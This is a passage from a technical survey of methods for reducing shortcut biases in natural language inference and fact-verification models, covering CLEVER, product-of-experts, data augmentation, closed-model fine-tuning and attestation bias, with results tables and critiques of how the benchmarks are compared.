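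Of the four augmentation methods, paraphrasing came closest to helping without doing harm, and annotators agreed with its labels most often. In samples of 50 examples per method, they agreed with 92.9% of the labels for paraphrases, 88.1% for predicted words, 84.0% for swapped texts and 82.0% for synonyms. None of the methods deliberately pairs the same hypothesis with different labels, so the results provide little evidence about contrastive pairs.

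Two simpler changes produced larger gains. For RoBERTa-base, adding three other NLI datasets to MNLI raised the average over seven kinds of challenge test from 77.8% to 80.7%. The gain came from the two human-written datasets, SNLI and Adversarial NLI. The third, made up of 250,000 examples converted from other tasks, added nothing. Replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-large, without any debiasing, raised the same average from 72.4% to 81.5%.

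### CLEVER: subtracting the bias from the answer

CLEVER, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Counterfactual Debiasing for Fact Verification*, corrects the answer after training. It trains one BERT model on claims with evidence and another on claims alone, then subtracts the second model's probabilities from the first's:

score(label) = p(label | claim, evidence) − p(label | claim).

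In one example, the claim lists Virginia among the states where electrocution is an optional form of execution. The evidence lists Idaho instead of Virginia, so the correct label is "refuted". The claim-only model assigns "supported" a probability of 0.98, and the full model assigns it 0.89. CLEVER subtracts the first model's output from the second's, which leaves −0.09 for "supported" and +0.09 for "refuted", so it correctly predicts "refuted".

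With two labels, CLEVER answers "supported" whenever the evidence raises that label's probability above its claim-only value. This can overturn a correct answer. If the claim-only model gave "supported" 0.98 and the full model gave it 0.97, CLEVER would answer "refuted" even though both models favour "supported". The paper mentions a coefficient that controls the size of the correction but leaves it out of the formula. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that subtracting the claim-only output also removes useful information when a claim's wording contains no obvious bias.

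The comparison of CLEVER with other methods used BERT-base, trained on FEVER's supported and refuted claims with five random seeds. The Hard set consists of 3,317 FEVER examples that a claim-only model got wrong. "Calibrated PoE" adjusts the confidence of the bias-only model before using it. The table gives accuracy (%).

| Method | Symmetric FEVER | Hard | Adversarial FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.08 | 78.05 | 61.93 |
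| EDA | 72.93 | 78.22 | 62.12 |
| CrossAug | 78.88 | 82.19 | 61.72 |
| Re-weighting | 73.39 | 78.43 | 64.52 |
| PoE | 76.43 | 80.51 | 67.21 |
| Calibrated PoE | 78.55 | 82.31 | 66.98 |
| CLEVER | 84.73 | 90.17 | 68.34 |

CLEVER scored highest on all three sets, though its lead over PoE on Adversarial FEVER was smaller than PoE's variation between runs. The paper's headline improvement of 17.55% on Symmetric FEVER is relative to the baseline score and equals 12.65 points. CrossAug beat PoE by 2.5 points on Symmetric FEVER but trailed it by 5.5 points on Adversarial FEVER. In Lee and colleagues' own test, CrossAug's lead over PoE on Symmetric FEVER was 3.6 points.

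The Hard set is a one-sided test of CLEVER. In each of its examples, the claim-only model gives the wrong label more than half the probability, so subtracting that model's output always favours the correct label. If the same claim-only model was used to choose the examples and to supply the correction, CLEVER could not make any of the full model's correct answers wrong. The errors CLEVER introduces would appear on ordinary claims whose wording points to the correct label, but the main comparison includes no scores on ordinary FEVER data.

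Xu and colleagues argue that augmentation depends on the quality of the added data, and that its rules are too inflexible for claims that need several pieces of evidence. They also argue that inserting negations or antonyms would not help a model detect the conflict between Idaho and Virginia. This second objection doesn't fit CrossAug well, since CrossAug often replaces a name or a number. Later in 2023, Zhu and colleagues addressed the first objection with RACE, which makes consistent edits across several documents, but it raised average accuracy by less than a point.

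Augmentation also has the practical advantage of leaving the model and training objective unchanged, so it works with any classifier and adds no computation at prediction time. CLEVER has to run a second model for every claim, and PoE requires control over the training loss. Companies that let customers fine-tune a closed model usually accept only training examples, which rules out PoE but not augmentation.

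### Why the scores are hard to compare

Some of the largest gains are on tests whose examples resemble those the method adds to the training data. CrossAug's training examples share the structure of Schuster and colleagues' Symmetric FEVER, and Liu, Zheng and colleagues' swapping method did best on a test that swaps the two texts in MNLI examples. The table compares gains, in percentage points, on a similar test and a less similar one.

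| Method | Similar test | Gain | Less similar test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossAug | Symmetric FEVER | 6.8 | Adversarial FEVER | −0.2 |
| Swapped texts | Swapped MNLI pairs | 4.2 | HANS | −0.3 |
| CLEVER | Hard | 12.1 | Adversarial FEVER | 6.4 |
| PoE | Hard | 2.5 | Adversarial FEVER | 5.3 |

PoE is the exception because it gained more on Adversarial FEVER than on the Hard set, even though both PoE and the Hard set use a claim-only model. For the other methods, a gain on a test similar to the method is evidence that the model learned that particular contrast. A different test is needed to determine whether it learned anything broader.

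Chance differences between training runs are another problem, especially on HANS, because a single lucky run could make a debiasing method look successful. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but ranged from 0% to 66.2% on HANS examples that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

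In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava compared several debiasing methods, not including augmentation, with three seeds each. The best for BERT was a version of PoE that also re-weights examples by label and by the presence of each suspected pattern. It scored 65.0% on HANS, 12.6 points above ordinary training, with a standard deviation of 4.4. Plain PoE scored 63.8%, too close to tell which version is better. RoBERTa scored 74.5% with ordinary training, and the best method added only 4.1 points.

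Baselines also differ between studies. Without debiasing, BERT-base trained on MNLI scored 52.4% on HANS in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments and 63.8% in Liu, Zheng and colleagues'. Scores in the z-filtering and IBADR studies fell in between. This 11-point spread is about as large as the biggest gains from debiasing, so comparisons within a study are much more reliable than comparisons between studies.

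The ranking of methods can also change with the task. When Ravuru and Srivastava trained classifiers to detect toxic comments, the best method for BERT was to retrain only the final layer on balanced groups of examples. It raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0% to 71.8%, while plain PoE reached 66.0%. On NLI, the same method was no better than ordinary training.

### Fine-tuning closed-source language models

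Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *How to Improve the Robustness of Closed-Source Models on NLI*, tested whether the choice of training data still matters for larger models. The paper is another version of the study that filtered generated pairs by requiring eight identical labels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Command R on 10,000 SNLI examples each, then replaced up to 15% of the examples with harder or generated ones. The total stayed fixed, so any gain came from the content of the data. For comparison, they trained DeBERTa-large, a strong BERT-style classifier, on all of SNLI.

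The table gives accuracy (%), averaged over five runs. The six difficult test sets are those on which the ordinary fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70%, and the five easier sets include MNLI and an NLI version of FEVER.

| Model and method | SNLI | Difficult sets | Easier sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | 93.1 | 48.4 | 79.5 |
| DeBERTa-large, re-weighting | 91.8 | 52.0 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa-large, PoE | 87.7 | 54.0 | 74.5 |
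| GPT-4o-mini | 92.5 | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini, uncertain SNLI examples | 92.8 | 61.1 | 80.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple generated examples | 92.5 | 58.8 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, complex generated examples | 92.6 | 59.9 | 81.9 |
| Command R | 91.1 | 59.5 | 82.5 |
| Command R, simple generated examples | 91.0 | 56.5 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple generated examples | 92.7 | 69.8 | 82.9 |

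With less than 2% of the training data, all three language models beat DeBERTa-large by at least 11 points on the difficult sets. As in the 2020 comparison, using a stronger model helped more than debiasing a weaker one.

PoE appears to have raised DeBERTa's average on the difficult sets by 5.6 points, but the whole gain comes from one set, on which accuracy rose from 45.8% to 89.8%. Every example in that set is an implied entailment, so a model can do well there just by answering "entailment" more often. On the other five sets, PoE lowered the average from 48.9% to 46.9%. Re-weighting likewise produced a large gain on the implied entailments, but almost no change elsewhere.

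Simple generated examples improved all three language models on the easier sets. On the difficult sets, they helped Gemini by 3.9 points, slightly harmed GPT-4o-mini and lowered Command R's score by 3.0. Generated data that suits one model can therefore harm another. The complex examples did better than the simple ones on the difficult sets for GPT-4o-mini and Command R, but not for Gemini. (The two versions of the study give different scores for GPT-4o-mini with the filtered complex examples, 59.9% here and 60.9% in the other.)

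Stacey and colleagues achieved some gains without a generator by joining three SNLI hypotheses that shared a premise into one longer hypothesis. The new label is contradiction if any of the three is a contradiction, otherwise neutral if any is neutral, and entailment if all three are entailed. This rule can give a wrong label because two neutral hypotheses can contradict each other, as "The person is a man" and "The person is a woman" do. The joined examples raised GPT-4o-mini's average on the difficult sets by 1.2 points and lowered it on the easier ones by 0.7.

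Much of the benefit may come from limiting the damage done by fine-tuning. With only a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored about 85% on SNLI and 83% on the easier sets. Fine-tuning on SNLI raised its SNLI score but lowered its score on the easier sets. Adding simple generated examples brought the score on the easier sets back to 83%, but none of the data choices fully reversed the loss on the difficult sets. Someone who doesn't need high accuracy on SNLI-style text might therefore do better not to fine-tune.

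Stacey and colleagues chose a broad range of test sets rather than sets tied to a known bias, such as HANS or SNLI-hard. Their results show how well the models handle unfamiliar data, but not whether the models rely less on cues in the hypothesis.

### Remembered facts as a shortcut

Large language models also have a shortcut that comes from pretraining rather than NLI training data. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) calls it *attestation bias*, the tendency to accept a hypothesis because the model has learned that it is true, regardless of the premise. For example, "George Bush lives in Texas" does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but a model that associates Bush with Texan politics may answer that it does.

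Hypothesis-only bias comes from how people or generators wrote a dataset. For example, hypotheses containing "nobody" are nearly always labeled contradiction. Balancing the labels for each word can weaken this bias, but would not change the facts a model has memorized about Bush. Replacing Bush with an unknown person keeps the model from using those facts, but leaves any revealing words in place. Both biases let a model answer without using the premise, so a large model's high hypothesis-only score doesn't by itself show which one is responsible.

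Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, used generated training data against attestation bias. Their method has three steps:

1. A parser extracts relations between people, places and other entities from news articles. Relations that often connect the same entities suggest rules, such as "person X was assassinated in place Y" entails "person X died in place Y". A collection of such rules is called an entailment graph.
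2. A program fills each rule with random names of the right type. One result is the premise "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and the hypothesis "Steve Jobs died in London". Both sentences are false, but the first still entails the second.
3. Replacing the relation in a rule with another one gives examples without entailment.

The researchers fine-tuned four models on 5,500 positive and 5,500 negative samples. Because the names are random, a model's knowledge of the world does little to help it predict the labels.

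To measure the bias, Cheng and colleagues took Levy/Holt, a dataset of short sentences about named entities, and replaced the relation in each premise with a random one. Almost none of the new premises entail their hypotheses, although a manual check for the 2023 study found that 9.6% still did. They also asked each model whether each hypothesis was true. The bias score is

P(answers "entailment" | model considers the hypothesis true) − P(answers "entailment" | it does not).

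A model that used only the premise would score close to zero. The table gives this score in percentage points before fine-tuning, after fine-tuning, and with step-by-step reasoning prompts instead of fine-tuning. The other columns give the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all confidence thresholds (higher is better). "Swapped names" is Levy/Holt with random famous names in place of the originals.

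| Model | Bias before | Bias with reasoning prompt | Bias after | Swapped names, before / after | SNLI, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 26.0 | 15.1 | 7.6 | 61.0 / 68.9 | 85.1 / 85.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 22.6 | 13.0 | 60.0 / 72.3 | 85.5 / 85.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 13.9 | 6.0 | 59.1 / 71.0 | 87.5 / 86.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 19.2 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 69.6 / 76.7 | 90.0 / 89.9 |

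Fine-tuning cut the bias score by more than half in every model. Reasoning prompts also reduced the score, but they made all four models worse on the swapped names. Before fine-tuning, the models did worse with famous names than with rare ones, which supports the explanation that remembered facts were interfering. After fine-tuning, the difference almost disappeared.

As with CrossAug's results on Symmetric FEVER, the tests resemble the training data. The swapped-name test uses random names of the right type, as the training data does, and Levy/Holt's sentences have the same form as the rules. On SNLI, which has a different form and few named entities, scores changed by less than a point. Cheng and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models only with prompted ones, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of false statements from that of 11,000 ordinary NLI examples.

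Random names may also leave other shortcuts in place. The 2023 study describes a second bias, in which a model predicts entailment when the event in the hypothesis is more common in text than the one in the premise. This often gives the right answer. For example, "sprint" entails "run" and is rarer. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on NLI data strengthens a similar frequency bias. Fine-tuning on the entailment-graph data may also strengthen it, since "assassinated" is rarer than "died" whatever names are used, but Cheng and colleagues' main tests do not measure this.

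Models can set remembered facts aside more easily when the premise supplies everything the answer needs. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) studied questions that require a model to accept one false statement and combine it with a true fact from memory, and found that simple fine-tuning was not always enough. Fact verification is closer to Cheng and colleagues' task because the evidence comes with the claim. CrossAug's altered evidence, which contradicts real facts about a film, might therefore reduce attestation bias as well as claim-only bias, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

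Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, use a method that requires no training. A model rewrites the premise into several versions that it considers true, and the method combines the model's answers to the resulting questions. Like CLEVER, this corrects the answer at prediction time, but it requires several queries per example.

### Current models and deployed fact-checkers

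There seems to be no published test of whether the newest large models, as of late 2026, still use the shortcuts that HANS and Symmetric FEVER were designed to expose. Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, published in August 2026, used BERT and RoBERTa. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) studies training on SNLI, where product-of-experts training lowered a model's agreement with a hypothesis-only classifier from 49.9% to 45.0%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had strong results in Zhang's 2026 tests, but those tests concerned quantities in scientific text and did not measure whether the models answer from the claim alone.

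Somewhat older language models have other weaknesses. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) reviews a benchmark that applies 17 kinds of small edit to claims, including typing errors and phonetic misspellings. Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma all remained vulnerable to such edits. The benchmark can't show whether claim-only bias persists, because whether a model can handle misspellings doesn't show whether it uses the evidence or relies on wording in the claim, such as "did not".

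The survey finds few defences designed for automated fact-checkers, one of which is CLEVER. None of the debiasing studies discussed here reports that a deployed fact-checking service trains on the study's augmented data, so the evidence for these methods comes only from research benchmarks.
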